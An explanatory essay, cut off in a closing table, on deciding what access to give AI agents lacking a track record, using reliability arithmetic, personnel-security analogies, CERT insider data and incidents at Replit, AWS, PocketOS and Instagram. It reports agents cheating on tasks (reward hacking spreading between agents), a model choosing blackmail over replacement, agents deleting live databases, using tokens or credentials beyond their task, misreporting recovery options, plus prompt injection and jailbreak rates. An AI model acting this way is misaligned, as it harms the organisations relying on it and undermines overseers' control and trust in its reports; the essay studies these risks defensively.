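# Granting access to AI agents that have no track record

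## What a track record proves and why AI agents lack one

Organisations control access to what they own, such as databases, money, buildings and source code. They usually give a new employee little access at first and widen it as months pass without trouble, so what a person may access depends largely on past conduct. Many organisations now also give access to AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that take actions through tools, accounts or other software. An agent may exist for a single task, run in thousands of copies at once and be replaced by a newer model within months. There is then little past conduct to examine, so the organisation has to decide what access to grant on some other basis.

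Suppose a manager at a retailer asks an AI agent to tidy a database of 200,000 customers that is full of duplicates and dead email addresses. Each running copy of the agent, with its own task and context (the text it has in view), is an *instance*, so if the retailer splits the database among fifty copies, there are fifty instances. The retailer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who answers for it. The retailer's data team, which writes the agent's instructions and runs it, is the *operator*. A *privilege* is a permission to read, change, spend, delete or approve something. Tidying requires privileges to read, edit and merge customer records, but the account that the data team lends the agent may well also let it export the whole table and open the payments system, which the task doesn't require.

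*Least privilege* means giving an actor only the permissions its current task needs, so here the data team would remove the export and payment rights before the job starts. *Separation of duties* means splitting a sensitive process so that no single actor can complete it alone. The agent might list 4,000 records to delete, and an employee with a different account would check the list and run the deletion. Both controls work without any knowledge of the agent's past. They also take up the employee's time and stall jobs when a permission is missing, which is why organisations tend to relax them for people they have come to trust.

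### What a history does for an employer

A *track record* is past conduct that an organisation can tie to a particular actor and use to predict what that actor will do. A clerk who has handled customer files for three years without leaking one will probably handle them the same way next month, because the clerk is the same person doing the same work under the same rules. The clerk also has something to lose, since one theft would forfeit the good reference, and perhaps the promotion, that those three years could bring. Even an employer who cannot tell what the clerk is like can put some weight on that potential loss.

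Neither effect is as dependable as employers might hope. An *insider* is a person or system with legitimate access who could use it to cause harm. Paul Martin, who formerly ran the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, who researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute, note in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) that most known human insiders turned harmful only after they joined. They add that the most capable insiders may never be detected, so organisations mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of risk. Long service also tends to bring "privilege creep", in which people keep their old permissions when they change roles, so the employee with the longest clean record may end up with the most access.

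The second effect, having something to lose, nearly vanishes with an AI agent. The instance that tidies the database ends when the job ends, whether the job went well or badly, and it has no wage or licence to forfeit. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI system meaningfully accountable, and that there is no agreement about who should answer in its place. Threatening the system with replacement may not work as it does on staff. They cite a test, which they call contrived, in which a model had to choose between blackmailing its user and accepting its own replacement, and it chose blackmail. Their own version of deterrence is aimed at outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI system. Companies still have something to lose, such as the retailer's customers or the developer's sales. But if an account can be replaced freely, losing it is no penalty, and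 any reputation system for agents has to address this.

### What persists from one task to the next

When the retailer's staff speak of "the agent", they may mean any of several things, which last for very different lengths of time.

| Layer | In the example | How long it lasts | Can a record attach to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Years | Yes, but the record spans many models that behave differently |
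| Operator | The retailer's data team | Years | Yes, as evidence of how well the team sets up and supervises agents |
| Model version | One release of the model | Weeks to months | Yes, provided the developer does not alter the model under the same name |
| Prompt and tools | The tidying instructions and the database connection | Until someone edits them | Yes, if the operator logs each edit and starts a new record after it |
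| Account | The login through which the agent works | Until someone removes it | Yes, but several models, prompts and people may act through one account |
| Instance | The copy at work on one part of the database | Minutes to days | Hardly, because it ends before the record is long enough to use |

An agent's behavior depends jointly on its model version, its prompt, its tools and the material it reads. A useful track record therefore describes one combination of these, and it loses much of its value when any of them changes.

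Model versions change often. Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model meant for agents, on 2 September 2026. According to *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026), it was the company's third Flash release in six weeks. An operator who had watched the first of the three for those six weeks would have had a decent record of a model that Google had already superseded twice. An operator can preserve the record by staying with the old version while the developer still offers it, but then misses the improvements.

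Fifty instances of one version start out identical but can come to behave differently, because each reads a different part of the database and may exchange messages with the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task so that the work passes an automated check. The experiments used about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A track record from agents working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a team.

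Memory resets also break the link between an agent's past and future work. Unless the operator stores notes for later use, a new instance remembers nothing of what earlier ones did. If an employee corrects Monday's instance for merging the records of a father and son who share a name, Tuesday's instance is liable to merge them again unless somebody has written the correction into the prompt, whereas a clerk would remember it. But resets can help, because a new instance would presumably not carry over an earlier one's exposure to cheating. Vaid moved agents to a new problem where the shared record of teammates' work was empty. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

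Prompts also change over time, and Martin and Mercer use the term "prompt-rot" for the effect of small edits by well-meaning developers. Suppose someone on the data team tells the agent to treat customers with no orders in five years as inactive, and someone else tells it to delete inactive records. Each edit looks harmless, and the login and the model have not changed, but the agent now deletes customer records it used to leave alone. The log from before the edits is no evidence about this new behavior.

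### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the data team keeps the agent's version, prompt and tools fixed, logs every run and sees no failures in n runs. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

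After 3,000 clean runs, a failure rate of 0.1% is still possible. If the retailer's agents make 10,000 runs a day, that is 10 failures a day. This is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate may be zero. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, which here is about three failures a day. The team would need 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

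The same bound is much less worrying for a person, because people work slowly. After n runs without a failure, the bound still allows about three failures in the next n. The agents get through 3,000 records in about seven hours, while a clerk who handles 5,000 a year takes about seven months.

The failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. If the agent wrongly merges ten customer records a day, that is a nuisance, but the retailer can restore them from a backup. If the agent can also delete the backup, one failure a year may be too many. The harm depends on both the failure rate and the agent's privileges, and the retailer can cut those privileges on the first day, before there is any log.

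All of this assumes that future runs resemble past ones. If the data team adds exporting to the agent's job, n for exports is zero because the agent has not made any, and its three thousand clean merges are no evidence about how exports will go. A new model version also resets n to zero, or close to it, for every task. The team may reasonably guess that the new version resembles the old one, but the calculation does not include that guess.

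The 3/n bound assumes that inputs are drawn at random from the same pool, and an adversary violates that assumption more thoroughly. An attacker chooses inputs, keeps trying until one works and then reuses it, perhaps against all fifty instances. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from an AI security company, includes contests in which people try to break through models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, attempts against the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, the arithmetic behind the 3/n bound would give an attacker who made 1,000 of them a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

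A clean history can even add to the danger. Martin and Mercer point out that people may over-trust a model that is nearly always accurate and miss one very damaging falsehood. They think this can happen without any intent to deceive on the model's part, simply because staff stop checking.

Runs that influence one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the 3,000 runs came from 30 teams of 100 agents, and the agents in a team nearly always cheated together or not at all, the log would hold closer to 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the cheating rate would be about 10%. Vaid's results on how cheating spreads suggest that this is a practical concern.

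The log must also not have missed any failures. For its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It warned that the monitor may miss some cases, so its figures are lower bounds. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 3/n to 6/n.

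### Copies that pool their experience

A good reply to much of this is that every copy of a model version adds to the same record, while a person's record grows only as fast as one person works. At 10,000 runs a day, a version completes 140,000 runs in two weeks. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.002%, or one failure every five days at that volume. The clerk, at 5,000 records a year, would need 28 years to match it. On this view, AI agents do have a track record, but it belongs to the model version rather than the instance, where employers have been looking for it.

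This seems right for frequent tasks whose results somebody can check, and even releases two weeks apart would leave time for a respectable record. The pooled record also makes mistakes more informative. One bad merge is evidence about every copy of that version with the same prompt and tools, whereas one clerk's carelessness is only weak evidence about the other clerks. The data team can also correct all the copies at once.

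The argument is weakest for the privileges that matter most. The retailer may merge thousands of records a day, but it migrates the whole database perhaps once in several years, so even many copies of the agent can't build up a long series of comparable migrations. It could learn from other companies' logs if they published them, but their prompts, tools and data would differ from its own. Pooling experience across copies also carries a shared risk, because an input that confuses one copy may well confuse all of them at once, whereas an input that confuses one of a hundred human clerks will probably not confuse the rest.

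### What the developer's name is worth

An employer who knows nothing else about an applicant looks at where the applicant trained. The closest equivalent for an agent is its developer's name, which outlasts any model. But models from the same developer can differ greatly. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% on the same benchmark for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out eleven weeks before Gray Swan's November report on Neon.

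Faisal describes a case similar to tidying a database. An agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had access to the store for a legitimate purpose, and a check of free space alone would have passed the work.

The spread extends beyond Google's older models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. An operator who had judged Opus 5.5 by its predecessor would have been too pessimistic, which is a less serious mistake than being too optimistic. Small differences may be noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but noise of that size can't explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%.

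The developer's name is still useful to a buyer. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so choosing by developer alone would have worked better than choosing at random. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A good record at one kind of restraint does not transfer to another, so the retailer would need to know which of the two hazards its customer database is more exposed to.

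The retailer also cannot infer its own failure rate from these figures, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to see whether agents cheat, and everyday work may offer fewer or more chances to do so. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even so, figures for a named version are far closer to what an operator needs than a general opinion of its developer.

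### Borrowing from personnel security

Employers have always had to let people in before knowing them well. This is most true of contractors and temporary staff, and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected many cases in which they caused harm. Martin and Mercer ask how many of the practices employers developed in response would work for AI systems. They sort these practices into *pre-trust measures*, the checks an organisation makes before granting access, and *in-trust measures*, such as monitoring, which it applies while access lasts. Both rest on governance and culture, which the two authors call foundations.

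Before trusting a job applicant, an employer checks their identity, criminal record, education, work history and perhaps debts or suspicious associates. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks applies directly to an AI system, but they suggest analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. The place where a developer designed and trained the system might be roughly equivalent to a person's nationality and schooling. Tests of honesty and rule-following would replace the interview. But the developer writes the model card and has a product to sell, so the card, like a CV, comes from an interested party.

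An AI system has no criminal record, but Martin and Mercer think that a body such as AISI could keep one. A rough public version already exists. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, including 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorised access. The site presents these as reports, not verified events, and an AI classifier sorted them. It doesn't count the runs that went well, so a widely used model could top the list just because more people use it. The retailer could therefore learn from the reports what sort of thing goes wrong, but not how often.

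AI systems are easier to test than job applicants. Martin and Mercer observe that they are endlessly patient and that a tester can put them through many automated tests very quickly. The retailer could give a candidate agent a copy of the database with planted duplicates and a few tempting shortcuts, run the test a thousand times overnight, and repeat this after each update. Retesting matters because, as Martin and Mercer warn, an upgrade may change how a system behaves without receiving the scrutiny that the original did.

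For the in-trust stage, they point to tools that flag unusual behaviour on a network or stop sensitive data from leaving it, and to confidential channels for colleagues to report worries. The tools that flag unusual behaviour often compare a user with that user's own past, and a new instance has none. The data team would have to compare it with other instances on the same task, or set fixed limits, such as an alarm when any instance touches more than 500 records in a minute.

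Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors check one another's work as a substitute for watchful colleagues. A second copy of the same model might share the first one's blind spots. In Vaid's experiments, after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. This suggests it would be safer to hide rejected work from other agents as well as keep it out of the database.

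It is hard to say how much confidence any of this deserves. Martin and Mercer argue by analogy and report no trial of their measures on AI systems. They describe the evidence on insider risk as "weak" for people and AI alike, and they say there is limited evidence that many established personnel security practices work. A retailer that copies its staff vetting for its agents may be copying a practice that never did much good. But it can test a control more easily on agents than on staff, by running the same agent on the same test database with and without the control, as many times as it likes.

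## Coding agents that inherited their operators' access

Many agents get their access without anyone deciding how far to trust them. When a programmer starts a coding agent on a laptop, it runs under the programmer's own account and can reach every file and service that the account can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US government's standards institute, describes this as one of several common shortcuts. People also give agents their passwords or long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends to an online service instead of logging in. A key doesn't prove who is using it, so any person or program that finds one can use it.

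The person's track record then stands in for the agent's. If an engineer earned the right to change live systems through five years of careful work, an agent running under the engineer's account has the same right in its first minute, and the logs record its actions under the engineer's name. NIST objects that this weakens accountability because the organisation can no longer show who did what. The more immediate danger is that the agent can do far more than its task requires. Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 depended on that excess access.

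### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an online service in which customers describe an app and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, tried it in July 2025. He asked the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After nine days of work, he told the agent to freeze the code. When he came back, it had erased the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

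Lemkin had not given the agent any unusual privilege. Replit's apps at the time used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a company announcement that PulseAugur reproduces, so an agent that could build the app could also wipe its data. Only the freeze required the agent to hold off, and Lemkin had imposed it by typing an instruction into the chat, which did not change the agent's permissions.

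A rollback restored the data after the agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible, according to his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, an agent's own report is a poor guide to the damage it has done. SaaStr advises companies to verify their backups without relying on an AI system's information about them.

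Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV quotes him promising Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The company began to separate development databases from live ones and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent's changes can still reach it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies to the live database any structural changes made with the agent in the development copy, including deleted columns and tables. The user therefore has to notice a missing column before publishing.

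### AWS, December 2025

Unlike Replit's customer, who was new to the tool, the users in the next case were professional engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They were using the company's own coding agent, Kiro. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to look at their cloud spending. The Decoder places the outage in one of two regions in mainland China. Neither side mentions any lost data.

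Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved had not needed it.

Amazon replied within a day or so that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and said no customer had asked about it. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff extra training.

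The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Financial Times described an earlier one involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, and quoted Amazon as saying that "in both instances" the cause was user error. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two accounts may be compatible, because Amazon had also told the newspaper that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service. They may disagree about what counts as affecting AWS.

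Amazon's reply does not contest what Kiro did in December. If the company is right about the cause, the remedy is to correct the engineer's role and look for the same error in other roles. The agent would need no special treatment, because a script or a tired engineer with that role could have done equal damage. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from one another, argues instead that AWS made a structural decision to give an agent a human operator's permissions, in a system where the safeguard for humans was a colleague asking whether they were sure. On that view, an engineer's role is too broad for an agent even when it is configured correctly. The agent should have its own narrower role, and deletions should wait for approval however senior the engineer is.

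Amazon is right that the role made the deletion possible, but that doesn't explain why it happened. An engineer fixing a fault in a cost-reporting tool would presumably seldom delete the whole environment, and might well tell someone first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Its choice of peer review as a remedy also suggests that the role wasn't the whole problem. If it were, correcting the role would have been enough, whereas peer review also guards against bad decisions by people and agents whose roles are set correctly.

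### PocketOS, April 2026

The agent at AWS at least used permissions that belonged to the engineer running it, but the agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms, found its permissions in a file. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the incident happened on Friday 24 April 2026. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, for a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system.

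The agent hit a mismatch between credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, which works like an API key, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The whole episode took nine seconds and deleted the live database, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

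The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and Cursor advertised guardrails against damage to live systems. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed it would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model can write a plausible account of an action without any record of what led to it, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. It does show that the agent had access to the rules and that nothing outside the agent enforced them. Crane concludes that the token system and the code that handles deletions should enforce such rules.

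On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all of the data. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface.

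Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that this one was the broadest type. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. But the workspace, project and environment limits only restrict where a token works. Of the options he lists, he describes only the one for third-party apps as limiting what the holder may do. A token confined to the live environment might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete the database there, even though PocketOS only wanted the token for managing domains.

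Railway also made its API hold deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers can undo a deletion. Its dashboard already did this, but the API, which programs use, had deleted volumes at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Agents mostly work outside the dashboard, so the safeguard rarely covered them. The delay protects data equally well from a careless agent, a careless engineer and a thief with a stolen token.

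The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, puts some of the blame on PocketOS. It points out that tools like Cursor have approval checks, but users switch them off and have no trouble until something eventually goes wrong. This criticism seems fair, although an approval check would have helped only if Crane had recognised what the command would delete.

In a far larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used credentials that nobody had granted them at another company, Hugging Face (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*).

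### The confused deputy

Nobody at Replit, AWS or PocketOS was trying to cause harm. Broad inherited access becomes more dangerous when someone is trying to, because an outsider with few privileges can get an agent with many privileges to act for them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier involving a compiler, a program that translates code, which customers of the company Tymshare ran on a shared computer.

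Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. That customer had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

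Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Years of trouble-free use before that change would not have been evidence of how the compiler would behave after it. The compiler was acting on authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file.

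Meta's support assistant for Instagram repeated the pattern in 2026. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) sets out what happened:

1. Meta gave the assistant the privilege to attach a new email address to a user's account and send a password-reset link to it.
2. An attacker opened a chat and asked the assistant to attach the attacker's address to somebody else's account.
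3. The assistant made the change with its own privilege. The attacker had none over that account.
4. A separate part of the system should have checked that the address belonged to the account, and did not.
5. The reset link went to the attacker, who took over the account.

Meta's breach notice lists 20,225 people affected. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the attacks began on 17 April and that Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta's defence resembles Amazon's. The Verge's *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* reports that Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug elsewhere. Stack Overflow largely accepts this but adds that a human support worker might have refused to redirect a celebrity's recovery email for a stranger. Companies often rely on such refusals without writing them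 down as rules, so they lose that protection when an agent takes over the job.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing records because the customer never had one. Stack Overflow proposes a simpler version for agents, in which the function that changes a recovery address checks who has logged in and refuses unless that person owns the account. The login system supplies the identity, so an attacker can't change it by typing into the chat.

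This would have stopped the Instagram attacks, but it does less against indirect prompt injection. If an engineer's coding agent opens a file in which an outsider has hidden a command to delete the database, the identity check passes because the logged-in user is the engineer, who has the right to delete it. Restricting what the agent can do with its credentials limits the damage, which is why Stack Overflow also recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single kind of action, and human approval or a fixed rule for anything irreversible.

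### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn these requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

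Some of this increase may not reflect growing trust. People who complete 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the agent from the beginning than those who gave up after 30. Anthropic also notes that the default setting pushes new users towards approving everything by hand, so part of the rise may come from users switching to settings they already preferred.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong approach, because the user has time to notice and redirect it, but this kind of supervision would not have helped Crane, who had only nine seconds to react.

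Approving each action may not have helped him much either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the checks. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not bad in itself. Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people notice the dangerous ones. The vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automated classifier, blocked 89% of them.

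The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than Crane, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the test setting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

The classifier judges an action by what it would do and whether it fits the user's request, so it can work on agents with no track record. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the changes at AWS and PocketOS were of that kind.

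### When the model changes

Anthropic counts experience by account, so a user's 750th session counts as experienced even if a new model replaced the old one the day before. The user may well trust the new model as much as the old one. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that growing trust may be part of it. If users had become cautious again with each new model, turn lengths would probably have dipped after each release.

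Some of what experienced users have learned is useful with any model. Someone with 750 sessions knows how to describe a task, which automated tests to trust and how to restore a backup. But their sense of which jobs the agent tends to get wrong applies to a particular model. It can lead them to trust a different model too much or too little, as Gray Swan's cheating rates for Claude Opus 5 and the much lower rates for its successor suggest.

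A newer model can still make an older model's mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The incident happened in July 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 made the same mistake at PocketOS. Two incidents can't show which model makes the mistake more often, but a user who had turned off approvals because they believed the newer model no longer made it would have been wrong.

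Saved permissions are more certain than a user's habits to carry over to a new model. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python program. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. Each rule specifies a command but not which model may run it, so a permission granted after months with one model applies to the next model from its first day. A team could clear its rules whenever the model changes and approve deletions by hand for a while, but new models are released every few weeks, so it would be doing this for much of the year.

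## Contractors in the CERT insider-threat files

A contractor may start with administrator rights and leave three months later, and many managers consider such workers more dangerous than permanent staff. CERT's files on insider incidents, collected since 2001, allow a partial check of that belief.

### How CERT collects its cases

The collection began as a joint project with the US Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) reports that researchers searched news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and found 149 incidents in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. They traced each incident back from the harm to when the insider first had the idea. They then used police reports, court records and interviews to answer several hundred questions about the person, the organisation and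 the technical method.

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) reports that coders now follow a codebook that defines each item, and that a second coder checks the first one's work against the sources. By 2021 the CERT collection held more than 1,600 incidents, according to *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021).

*Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) defines a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who had authorised access and intentionally used it to do harm. The CERT files include only cases that meet this definition, so the deletions at Replit and PocketOS wouldn't have qualified, because nobody meant any harm. The sixth edition (CERT National Insider Threat Center, 2018) widened the definition of insider threat to include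 unintentional damage, but CERT's published figures on contractors still cover only malicious insiders.

Most cases also ended in court. O'Reilly's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, from CERT's book, states that a US court found the insider guilty in every incident. The early files were less strict about this. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) includes a city employee who deleted files after missing a promotion and who resigned without facing charges.

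### The partners' share

CERT's term *trusted business partner* covers any outside firm or person that an organisation hires for a service requiring inside access. It includes a company that processes another company's insurance claims, as well as individual consultants, contractors and temporary staff.

*Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, lists 20% of insiders as partners, 73% as non-partners and 7% as unknown. Of the partners, 59% came through a partner organisation, 30% were contractors, 4% were individual consultants, 2% were temporary employees and 5% were unknown. Contractors were therefore about 6% of all insiders, and temporary employees about 0.4%.

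Nine years earlier, the larger group had instead been contractors, consultants and temporary staff. Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Spotlight On*, found 45 partner cases among more than 300, of which 34 involved this group and 11 involved employees of a firm providing an outsourced service. Cases of the second kind rose from under 4% of the whole collection to about 12% over those nine years.

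Some of this growth is probably real, since Silowash and colleagues also noted a rise in crimes by partners' employees. But the Software Engineering Institute warns that its categories and definitions change over time. A contractor paid by a staffing firm could fall into either group, so relabelling may explain part of the shift.

### Offences, motives and access

The 2010 report is still useful because it separates the two groups and describes what each did. A third of the victims were government bodies, a quarter were IT and telecommunications companies, 12.5% were in manufacturing, and 10.4% were in banking and finance.

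| | Employees of a partner firm (11 cases) | Contractors, consultants and temporary staff (34 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 82% | 12% |
| Theft of intellectual property | 18% | 24% |
| Sabotage | 0% | 65% |
| Motive: financial gain | 73% | 12% |
| Motive: revenge | 0% | 53% |
| Held a technical job | 27% | 79% |
| Used authorised access | 100% | 38% |

The first group has only 11 cases, so one case moves a figure by nine percentage points. The report also gives conflicting figures for revenge, 53% in its table and 66% in its text, but revenge was the most common motive among individual contractors on either figure.

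Weiland and colleagues illustrate the first group with a claims processor at a partner firm. The victim organisation had given the firm ten accounts on its system. The processor noticed that an expedited claim needed no second approval, tried one in her boyfriend's name, and waited to see whether anyone would react. When nobody did, she went on to submit more than sixty false claims of $100 to $1,500 each, costing the organisation over $75,000, until a routine audit found too many expedited claims from one account. Two workers handling food stamps for a state agency also found that expedited cases didn't need a supervisor's authorisation.

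The individual contractors mostly held technical jobs, and 62% of them used access they were not authorised to have. Some used an account that the organisation should have closed, while others used a colleague's account or a hidden one they had created. Many wanted revenge because the organisation had not renewed their contract or given them the permanent job they expected.

### Are short-term staff the greater danger?

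Weiland and colleagues (2010) cite a survey in which executives ranked contractors and temporary staff as the greatest internal risk. They counter that such workers committed only 34 of more than 300 crimes, far fewer than direct employees did. But most organisations also have far more employees than contractors, so these counts don't show whether a contractor is less likely than an employee to commit a crime.

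Suppose a firm has 900 posts for employees and 100 for contractors. Over ten years it catches eight employees and two contractors sabotaging its systems, so contractors account for 20% of incidents. The employees all stay the whole ten years, but each contractor is replaced after a year, so the firm uses 1,000 contractors in total. Eighty of the employee posts and 50 of the contractor posts come with administrator rights, and all ten saboteurs had those rights.

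| Incidents over ten years | Employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 posts | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Per 100 people who held a post | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Per 100 posts with administrator rights | 10 | 4 |

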